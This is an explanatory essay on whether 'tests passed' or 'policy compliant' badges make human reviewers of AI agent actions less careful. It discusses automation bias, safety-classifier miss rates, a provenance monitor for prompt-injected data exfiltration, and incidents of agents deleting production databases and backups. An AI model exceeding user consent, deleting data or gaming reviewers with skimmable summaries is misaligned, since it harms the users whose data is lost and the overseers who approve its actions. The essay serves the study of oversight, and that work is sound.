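# Do verification badges on AI actions make human reviewers less careful?

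## What a verification badge certifies and what the reviewer still has to judge

A verification badge is a mark on a reviewer's screen, such as "tests passed", "policy compliant" or "verified", showing that an AI system's action or output has passed some check. AI agents are programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf. Badges matter more now that these agents often stop before a consequential step and ask a person to approve it. The check behind a badge is often a formal gate, which is a step such as a test suite, policy check or sign-off that an action must pass before it goes ahead.

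In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening in it to reduce risk sufficiently. They say the overseer needs power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. A badge gives the reviewer one relevant fact, but it is an open question whether it also discourages them from looking for others.

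Suppose an agent looking after a company's servers proposes deleting a set of old backups. Next to the approve button, the screen shows "policy check passed". This is accurate, because the agent has permission to delete files in that store and the required retention period has expired. But the company is moving its database to a new system tomorrow, and the engineers will need those backups if the move goes wrong, so deleting them now is a bad idea even though it breaks no written rule.

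A badge's scope is the set of properties that its check examined, in this case permission and age. The check worked correctly but did not examine tomorrow's migration, so the deletion is an out-of-scope error, a fault that the check could not have found however accurate it was.

Agents sometimes delete things that people still need. Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after its coding agent Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Kiro's changes normally require approval from two people, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans*. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car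 rental firms, wiped the production database and all its backups with a single command to the cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Neither report mentions a badge. In both cases, as in the backup example, the agent was able to delete something and nobody who knew the wider context stopped it.

### What stands behind the mark

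A badge for passed tests means that the software gave the expected results on inputs that somebody chose. For the backup job, tests could confirm that the deletion script removes expired files and leaves the rest alone. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and hardly anyone writes a test for what is on the next day's calendar. The reviewer may barely notice this gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a set of code changes that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified.

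An automated policy check, like the one in the backup example, compares a proposed action with written rules. A safety classifier is a looser check in which a model judges whether the action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one in detail. The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands that the coding agent proposes to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive but false justification cannot sway the verdict, and the results of earlier commands, where an attacker could plant instructions. A note about the migration in a file that the agent had just opened would therefore never reach the classifier.

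The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger correctly but treated partial consent as full consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says risky actions may also pass when the system lacks context about the user's environment, a situation very close to the backup case. The classifier might still stop that deletion, since its default rules block mass deletion of cloud storage, but it might well allow it if the user had asked the agent to clear out expired backups. Claude Code runs this classifier in place of a human approver, so the 17% is the classifier's own miss rate and doesn't measure how a person would respond to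 its verdict as a badge.

Policy checks that examine one step at a time can also miss violations that depend on earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Midway, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the file is a violation because of where its contents came from several steps earlier. They propose a monitor that tracks the ancestry of each file and returns "allowed", "violation" or, when the record is incomplete, "unknown", which a plain pass mark cannot express.

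In the invoice case, the user had stated the restriction, so a monitor with a longer memory could enforce it. A longer memory wouldn't help in the backup case, because nobody had written a rule against deleting expired backups the day before a migration.

A formal proof offers the most certainty of any badge and is probably the easiest to read too much into. It shows by logical deduction that, under stated assumptions, a program has a stated property for every possible input, not just the tested ones. Someone could correctly prove that the deletion script never touches an unexpired backup, and the company would still lose the files it needs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that such verification tools allow higher-confidence assurances about AI models but rest on assumptions and rarely match the performance of other methods in practice. The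 reviewer has to judge whether the assumptions hold today and whether the proved property is the one that matters.

A certificate for a whole system is further removed from the action on the screen than a check of that particular action. An assessor looked at the agent, or at its maker's procedures, at some earlier date and on a sample of tasks that did not include the action now under review. The evidence behind such certificates is also weaker than in older industries. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in real use, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. In one study they describe, models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about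 as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Critics use the term "certification theatre" for procedures that give the appearance of assurance without the substance.

That leaves sign-off by a named person, which could in principle cover everything, including the migration, because a colleague can ask whether the deletion is wise. But the name alone doesn't show what the colleague looked at. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats sign-off as a claim that needs its own evidence: how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, what the screen showed them about consequences, and whether they catch harmless-looking but materially wrong proposals inserted by testers. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows.

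A signer may approve an action with little scrutiny because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. Requiring two people to approve can also encourage social loafing, which is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Other signers lack the facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Even careful signers disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people judged whether each of 125 agent actions was too risky to run unattended, and their agreement reached only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a different engineer might have rejected the action on the backups.

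### Names for the ways reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated verdict instead of searching and judging for oneself. Mosier and colleagues define it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes their full definition. In the backups case, a reviewer shows this bias by reading "policy check passed" and never opening the schedule.

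Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, the reviewer never thinks of the migration because no warning about it appears. A commission error is following an automated verdict that is wrong. Suppose instead that the policy check misreads a date and passes the deletion of backups that the company must keep for another year, and the reviewer approves it although the correct date is on the same screen. Badges that mean "no problem found" seem especially likely to cause omission errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias in medicine is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which is the closest clinical parallel to a pass mark.

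Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A reviewer who looked at the schedule before each of the first ten deletions, but stopped looking after fifty pass marks, has become complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire for the trait, finds broad agreement that the word applies when someone monitors a system below a normative rate and failures result. So rare checking is not complacent in itself. If the policy check almost never gets a date wrong, a reviewer can reasonably stop verifying dates. But that record gives no reason to stop thinking about migrations, which the check never examined.

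These are failures of calibrated trust, which Wischnewski (2023) describes as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. A reviewer with calibrated trust relies on the system in each case as much as its reliability justifies. They treat the badge as good evidence about permission and expiry, then consider what else is happening that week.

### Trusting more, checking less, letting more through

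People often treat three questions as one: whether a badge makes reviewers trust more, whether it makes them check less, and whether more bad actions get through. Evidence on one of these questions can be nearly useless for answering another.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by asking people about it. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that it guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. How carefully people check a system often varies with their trust in it, but checking has other causes too. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when they viewed AI favourably, and also when corrections took more effort. The study tested suggestions without a badge, but effort also matters when there is one. A reviewer who doubts the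 policy check may still skip the schedule because opening it takes three clicks.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One developer they interviewed reads nothing the agent produces when facing a three-hour deadline. The same developer says of the agent, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Calling such behaviour over-reliance misidentifies the cause, and Alberdi (2009) warned that using the term can reflect a misunderstanding and lead to ineffective remedies, such as more training.

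Approval rates are a poor measure of how carefully reviewers check, because reviewers should approve more often if agents improve. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that among 241 people reviewing code from GitHub's Copilot agent, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points over time, which could reflect either earned trust or habit. The effort reviewers put into their comments pointed toward habit. The study observed repeated review but did not compare the same code with and without a badge.

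How many errors get through depends on the quality of the check as well as on the reviewer. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation, with correct software alerts, incorrect ones or none. In the simplest scenarios, correct alerts cut the prescribing errors that students missed by 38.3%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 33.3%. If both kinds of alert made students less vigilant, which the error counts can't show, this did net harm only when the alerts were incorrect. The study tested alerts on students' own prescriptions, so it is only indirect evidence about badges on an AI's actions.

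How much a badge can reduce care also depends on how carefully reviewers checked without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers, who saw ordinary permission prompts with no badge, stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, which left little checking for a badge to reduce. Evaluations need to count approvals of legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones, because reviewers who rejected everything would block every unsafe action but stop all useful work. Hossain and colleagues measured both when they gave reviewers fuller evidence about each request, again without showing a verdict. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with a conventional prompt to 24.2% with their consequence-based interface, while approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

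Most of this evidence comes from people judging suggestions or plain requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about suggestions also apply to actions an agent takes by itself. Experiments that vary only the badge are even rarer, so three views remain possible.

- Badges weaken human judgement: the mark gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking, and the loss is worst for faults outside its scope, such as the migration.
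- A reliable check should take over part of the review: attention is scarce, so a reviewer who leaves permissions and expiry dates to the machine has more of it for the migration.
- Labels change people very little: workload, habit and the cost of looking decide how closely a reviewer reads, and the backups would probably have met the same fate with no badge on the screen.

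## The case that badges weaken human judgement

Badges could weaken judgement even if reviewers are diligent and the checks are good. Reviewers look harder at actions that seem likely to be wrong, and a pass mark makes the whole action seem less likely to be wrong. But the check only reduces the chance of faults within its scope. The reviewer of the old backups might look less carefully at the migration as well as the permissions, even though the check covered only permissions. An excellent check might make this worse, because reviewers who learn that the mark is almost always right about permissions may also become more confident about questions nobody checked.

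Badges could weaken human judgement in four ways. Reviewers may shift their attention to work that seems to need it more, feel that the checker shares the responsibility, miss faults because they become so rare among checked items, and approve out of habit. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators, X-ray screening and courtrooms, so it supports this view only by analogy.

### Flying with an automated monitor

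Much of this literature goes back to an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about modern cockpits. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the monitor could be wrong and said that the gauges and map were always right.

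The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students flying with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students flying without it missed only 0.18 (3%). These misses were omission errors. On another six events, the monitor gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them made this commission error all six times.

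The aided students guessed that the monitor announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underestimated it and still failed to check it, so blind faith in the machine doesn't explain the failure. This is another reason to treat trust and checking as separate things.

The aided students also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the monitor handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it got wrong. So in this experiment the monitor did net harm only if a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88. The experiment didn't measure how harmful the mistakes were, but people worried about badges can argue that out-of-scope errors are far worse than that, and they may well be right. Losing the backups on the eve of a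 migration, for example, is much worse than waiting a day to delete them.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain results like these through attention in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. People with several things to watch look less at whatever a machine seems to be handling and more at the rest. Since the machine usually works, this habit usually does no harm and persists. When the machine does fail, they may miss evidence that is in plain view because they are no longer looking for it. On this account, people become complacent mainly when tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick and the gauges did. An engineer who approves an agent's requests between other jobs is in a similar position.

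Skitka's tracking results don't fit this account very well. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target more accurately, but the two groups did about equally well and reported equal effort. The monitor may have freed too little attention to matter, or the students may not have used it for anything in particular. Likewise, a reviewer who stops checking expiry dates because of a badge won't necessarily start thinking about migrations.

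Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Skitka's second experiment trained 144 students in one of three ways. Some learned that they could check the monitor's instructions against the instruments, and others learned that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither that word nor telling students that they must check made a significant difference. Learning about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged.

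This finding is discouraging for anyone hoping to train reviewers to use badges well, since a pass mark seems more likely to cause omission errors. People may find it easier to learn to question an on-screen instruction than to remember to check when nothing has appeared. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, but Skitka reports the same bias among pilots flying in pairs in a parallel simulator study.

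### Sharing the job with the checker

A different explanation is social loafing, in which people sharing a task may each feel that their own effort matters less. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as the same people did alone. A reviewer might similarly see a policy check as a colleague who shares responsibility for the deletion and has already done their part.

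Some evidence suggests that people can feel a machine relieves them of some responsibility. In the first flight experiment, students who agreed that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after flying, so those who had relied on the monitor may simply have been describing what they had done.

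The second experiment also compared students flying alone with students flying in pairs, and the pairs missed about as many events. The students missed roughly 31% of the unannounced events on average. If both members of a pair had watched independently and each missed 31%, they would both have missed the same event less than 10% of the time. Loafing could explain why the pairs did little better, but so could the 75 multiplication problems that the researchers gave the co-pilot.

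Neither result transfers easily to badges. People loaf partly because nobody can tell who did what, but a reviewer who clicks "approve" is usually named in the log, which might make them more careful. On the other hand, they can use the passed check as an excuse if something goes wrong. A later experiment, in which people inspected circuit boards that a robot had already inspected, is closer to the situation of a reviewer reading a pass mark.

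### Rare faults and repeated approvals

A formal gate also changes what reaches the reviewer. If it stops most bad actions, almost everything left is fine, and people are bad at spotting rare things. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff, and researchers have found it hard to reduce, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

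A hypothetical example shows what this could mean for badges. An agent proposes 1,000 actions, 500 of them faulty, and a reviewer working alone misses 7% of the faults, or 35. A gate that catches 495 of the faults leaves five, all outside its scope, among the remaining 505 actions, a fault rate of about 1%. If the reviewer's miss rate then rises to 30%, as miss rates did in Wolfe's experiment, an average of 1.5 of those five faults get through.

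A check can make the whole process much safer while making the reviewer worse at catching the faults that the check can't catch. In this example, the gate cuts the number of bad actions that go ahead from 35 to 1.5. But of the five faults that the gate could never have caught, the reviewer now misses 1.5 on average, more than four times the 0.35 they would have missed working alone. I made up the agent's error rate to match the experiment, and real numbers could make this tradeoff look better or worse.

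Researchers have several explanations for the misses. One, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, is that people get into the habit of answering "nothing here" more quickly, sometimes before they have found the target. Another is that searchers start to want stronger evidence before they report something rare, a change known as a criterion shift. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

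Some of these explanations are less worrying than others. A reviewer who requires more evidence before stopping a deletion, because bad deletions have become rare, may be making a reasonable adjustment. Inattention is more worrying because it isn't a response to the lower risk.

Older research on vigilance used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays up until the expert moves on. Approval requests usually stay open too, and the screening results suggest that this isn't enough to prevent misses. But unlike a tumour in a screening image, the migration doesn't appear on the approval screen, so a reviewer could read every word there without finding it.

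Habit can also build up even if faults don't become rarer. Someone who clicks "approve" fifty times with no ill effect has little reason to read the fifty-first request closely. Claude Code users approve nearly all the requests they see, though careful reviewers of a well-behaved agent would do the same. The Copilot reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* put less effort into their comments over time. If every request carries the same green mark, the reviewer may come to look only at the mark.

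### When each safeguard relies on the other

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines what happens when institutions rely on human reviewers. Green reviewed 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and the manuals for two controversial kinds of risk assessment. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that most of the evidence suggests they can't. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

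Green then argues that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no point in using the score unless it improves sentencing, and it can only do that by changing some sentences.

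Oversight also shifts blame onto the human reviewers. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, and both the vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they, not the officers, chose to use the system.

Green writes about human approval that makes an algorithm look safe, while a badge is an automated check that makes an action look safe to a human. The two can easily combine. A company might let an agent delete files because a person approves each deletion, and the person might approve because each one has passed a check. Each safeguard then becomes a reason to take less care with the other, and neither has dealt with the migration. Afterwards the company can point to the engineer's approval, even if it set the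 approval quota and designed the screen.

Some of Green's evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply defer to machines. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and detained more people as a result. Staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. The judges' decisions are consistent with Green's broader claim that people are bad at knowing when to overrule an algorithm, but that is different from claiming that an automated verdict makes people stop thinking.

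Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervision over months of use, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person using an agent also has to supervise it, but it produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. It keeps asking for approval, so the person learns to approve quickly. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skills fade and they lose track of what is going on around the task. When something goes wrong, they are less able to notice or fix it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because improving the machine leaves people less prepared for the cases that still need them.

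An engineer who used to run the backup deletions by hand would probably have known about the migration, because planning storage was part of the job. After a year of approving deletions that had already passed a check, the same engineer might not know about it. A badge could therefore do harm even if it didn't change how carefully anyone read that day's request.

Mitchell and colleagues cite one finding about a signal similar to a badge. Experienced developers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that poor review could affect training. If training treats approval as a sign of success, hurried approvals will reward agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will make the next review even more hurried. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes the related complaint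 that someone who understands nothing about an action can satisfy a process that asks only for approval or rejection. Lumbroso adds that, increasingly, either a second model vets such requests or a person receives them with a summarised justification.

This position paper relies on other people's studies and on users' reports of their own boredom. The training loop is a prediction about what could happen. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

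These critics also recommend automated checks for properties that require no judgement, to save the reviewer's attention for everything else. They worry about how the checks affect the reviewer afterwards, but they don't want fewer of them.

### A completed check is different from an alarm

The main objection to this evidence is that the classic experiments didn't involve badges. The flight monitor tracked a changing situation and issued instructions, so students who followed it were letting it make the decision. A badge shows that a particular check has finished and found no violation. Someone who reads "tests passed" has a piece of evidence but still has to decide what to do.

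Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, shows how a completed check can leave room for judgement. Tan distinguishes between whether a checker correctly applies its written specification and whether that specification covers everything the engineers need. In a trial analysis of an aircraft wing spar, an AI-generated design program passed all 23 of its automated checks. Later calculations gave reassuring stress figures, but there wasn't enough evidence that the figures would hold up on a finer computational grid, so the process didn't count them as a pass and referred the question to an engineer. Someone who thinks badges are harmful could accept all of this and still object that most approval screens show only a green mark, leaving the reviewer to work out what the check didn't cover.

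Another difference could make reviewers either more or less careful than the students were. The flight monitor made errors within its own scope, and students could have caught them by looking at a gauge. When an error is outside a badge's scope, the badge is correct, so nothing on the screen contradicts it. The commission errors are therefore a poor guide to the backups case, because the reviewer isn't following a false verdict. The omission errors are a better guide, though a clearly worded badge might remind the reviewer of what remains unchecked, while the silent monitor gave students no such reminder.

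The effect of rare faults seems the most likely to carry over to badges, because it depends on how often faults appear and not on whether the machine gives an alarm or a pass mark. But the badge itself might have little to do with the effect, since a gate that silently blocked bad actions would make faults just as rare. Judging whether a deletion is wise also may not work like searching an X-ray.

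The effect of habit should carry over to badges too, but habit can also make reviewers less careful without any badge. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands when they saw ordinary prompts.

The shift in attention seen in the flight experiments applies only partly to people reviewing AI actions. It should affect a reviewer who is busy with other work, but approval requests, unlike the gauge warnings, don't usually disappear after ten seconds. Reviewers can also sensibly pay less attention to what the check covered, and the harm comes from paying less attention to everything else too. The flight experiments couldn't separate these two effects because the monitor covered every event the students had to report.

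Shared responsibility is the least certain of the four. A monitor that gives instructions throughout a flight may feel like a partner in a way that a line reading "retention period expired" doesn't. A vaguer mark, such as "verified", might feel more like one, since it leaves unclear what the reviewer still has to do.

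## The case that a reliable check should take over part of the review

When a machine checks something well, a reviewer who repeats the check learns very little and has less time for everything else. On this view, a badge is meant to make reviewers check less, and it does harm only when they also skip things the machine hasn't checked.

### When a person should defer to a check

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates how much a person can gain from a machine that gives a yes-or-no signal. It rates both the person and the machine on sensitivity, which is how well each tells real problems from harmless cases. A sensitivity of 0 means guessing. If the person's sensitivity is H and the machine's is A, their highest possible combined sensitivity is roughly √(H² + A² − 0.3HA).

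A person and a machine that each have a sensitivity of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the machine's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is still 1, they reach about 2.06, which is hardly better than the machine alone. Even that small gain assumes that the person gives the machine's signal the right weight. If they overrule a much better machine too readily, the pair does worse than the machine alone, and if they rely too heavily on a poor machine, they do worse than they would have done without it.

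In most of the older experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave the machine's signal too little weight. One exception gives a reason to worry about badges. Participants listened for a faint sound, and a light indicated when the sound was likely. When the light was highly reliable, they seemed to listen less and rely on the light more, even though the sound alone was still the better guide.

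For the expiry dates in the backups example, the calculation favours deferring to the check, because software compares dates very reliably, unlike an engineer at the end of the day. But the calculation applies only when the person and the machine are judging the same question. The policy check never looked at the migration, so its sensitivity there is zero, and the same mathematics gives its pass mark no weight on that question. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) adds that a person and an aid outperform either alone only if the person can tell when to accept the advice. Knowing what a badge covers gives a reviewer one simple way to do this.

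### Working out when a badge does net harm

Whether a badge helps overall depends on five quantities:

- q₁ is the share of proposed actions that are bad in a way the check can find.
- q₂ is the share that are bad in a way the check can't find, which are the out-of-scope errors.
- c is the share of the findable bad actions that the check catches.
- h is the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches without the badge.
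- h′ is the share that the reviewer catches, among those that reach them, with the badge.

Without the badge, the reviewer misses (q₁ + q₂)(1 − h) of all actions. With it, a findable fault gets through only if both the check and the reviewer miss it, while an out-of-scope error gets through whenever the reviewer misses it. The total is then q₁(1 − c)(1 − h′) + q₂(1 − h′). The badge does net harm when this second total is larger, which happens when

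q₂(h − h′) > q₁[(1 − h) − (1 − c)(1 − h′)].

The left side is the extra errors outside the check's scope that get through because the reviewer is less careful. The right side is the reduction in findable faults that get through, after allowing for the reviewer's lower catch rate on those too.

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are bad in a way the check can find, and the check catches 90% of them. The reviewer used to catch 60% of bad actions and now catches 10%. These numbers are invented, and the drop in care is deliberately severe. The table shows how many bad actions go ahead for every 1,000 actions the agent proposes.

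| Out-of-scope errors (q₂) | Badge? | Findable faults missed | Out-of-scope errors missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 1% | Yes | 1.8 | 9 | 10.8 |
| 2% | No | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 2% | Yes | 1.8 | 18 | 19.8 |

If 1% of actions are out-of-scope errors, the badge reduces the total from 12 to 10.8, even though the reviewer is only one-sixth as likely to catch a bad action. If 2% are, the badge raises the total from 16 to 19.8. The break-even point is 1.24%. So a badge can make people much less careful without doing harm overall. Whether it does harm also depends on how many of the agent's mistakes fall outside the check's scope, which few companies are likely to have measured.

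The total counts every bad action equally. With out-of-scope errors at 1%, the badge prevents 6.2 findable faults but lets through five more out-of-scope errors, so the benefit disappears if an out-of-scope error does more than 1.24 times as much damage as a findable fault. The lost backups would probably be well above that threshold.

Widening the check's scope helps more than making it more accurate. Even a perfect check would raise the break-even point only from 1.24% to 1.6%, because most of the remaining misses are errors that it never examines. If out-of-scope errors started at 2% and the company brought half of them within the scope of the same 90% check, misses would fall from 19.8 to 11.7, whereas a perfect check with the old scope would leave 18.

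The check also changes what the reviewer should look for. At a 1% rate of out-of-scope errors, the agent proposes 30 bad actions in every 1,000, and 10 of them are out of scope. The check removes 18 of the other 20, so 12 bad actions reach the reviewer, including the 10 that are out of scope. The reviewer should therefore look mainly for out-of-scope actions rather than for expired permissions and wrong dates.

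Now that faults are rarer, the reviewer can also reasonably ask for stronger evidence before stopping an action. In signal detection theory, the mathematics behind Meyer and Kuchar's calculation, the required evidence rises in proportion to the odds against a fault. Here those odds rise from about 32 to 1 to about 81 to 1, so a sensible reviewer would want about two and a half times as much evidence. But this applies to faults in general. The chance that a given request contains an out-of-scope error hasn't fallen, because the 982 remaining requests still include ten of these errors.

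Careful reading also takes time. Suppose it takes one minute longer than a glance and raises the catch rate from 10% to 60%. Before the check is added, spending that extra minute on each of 1,000 requests stops 15 more bad actions, at a little over an hour each. After the check is added, spending it on each remaining request stops only six more, at about 2.7 hours each. If a mistake takes two hours to fix, careful reading is worth the time before the check is added but not after. Preventing the loss of backups would justify the time in both cases.

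Ideally, reviewers would ease off only on the faults the check can find. If their catch rate fell to 10% for those faults but stayed at 60% for out-of-scope errors, misses would fall from 12 to 5.8 when out-of-scope errors are at 1%, and from 16 to 9.8 when they are at 2%. But people may not divide their attention so neatly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers were often highly confident while missing defects that had passed the automatic checks.

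### How much people catch without a badge

A catch rate of 60% may be too high. The best evidence that people catch much less comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic published it in August 2026, when it announced that a classifier would take over most approvals in Claude Code by default. The testers worked in a coding environment built for the study and knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a dangerous command appeared in place of a real one, and approving it had no effect.

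The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. One would expect a fall like this from approval fatigue.

If reviewers catch only 13.6% of bad actions without a badge, adding one can't make them miss many more. Suppose the reviewer stops looking altogether once the badge appears, and the other numbers stay as in the example. The badge then does net harm to a reviewer who used to catch 60% once out-of-scope errors exceed 1% of all actions. For a reviewer who used to catch 13.6%, the break-even point is about 11.2%, or more than five out-of-scope errors for every fault the check could find. The case for handing work to the check therefore depends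 heavily on how poor human review already is.

The two sets of results also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. It allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. If they had been as good at these commands as at the rest, they would have stopped about 16. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Meyer and Kuchar's mathematics predicts a small gain when one partner is much better than the other, but it assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes. Here, the testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, which is where a second reviewer would be most useful.

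But those 116 commands were dangers the classifier is meant to find, so they don't show how people would do on out-of-scope errors. An engineer who knows about the migration has information that no classifier has, and could use it to stop the deletion of the backups. The paid testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lacked such knowledge and had less to lose than someone whose own files are at risk. Both differences could make real users more careful than 13.6% suggests. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and a company that wants to replace human approval has an interest in a test where humans do badly.

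In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about their own work and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files. The share was nearly the same, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but they suggest that light reviewing isn't limited to paid testers.

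Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. General carefulness with code didn't seem to carry over to actions, but having something concrete to inspect may have. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs led to closer review of actions or the reverse.

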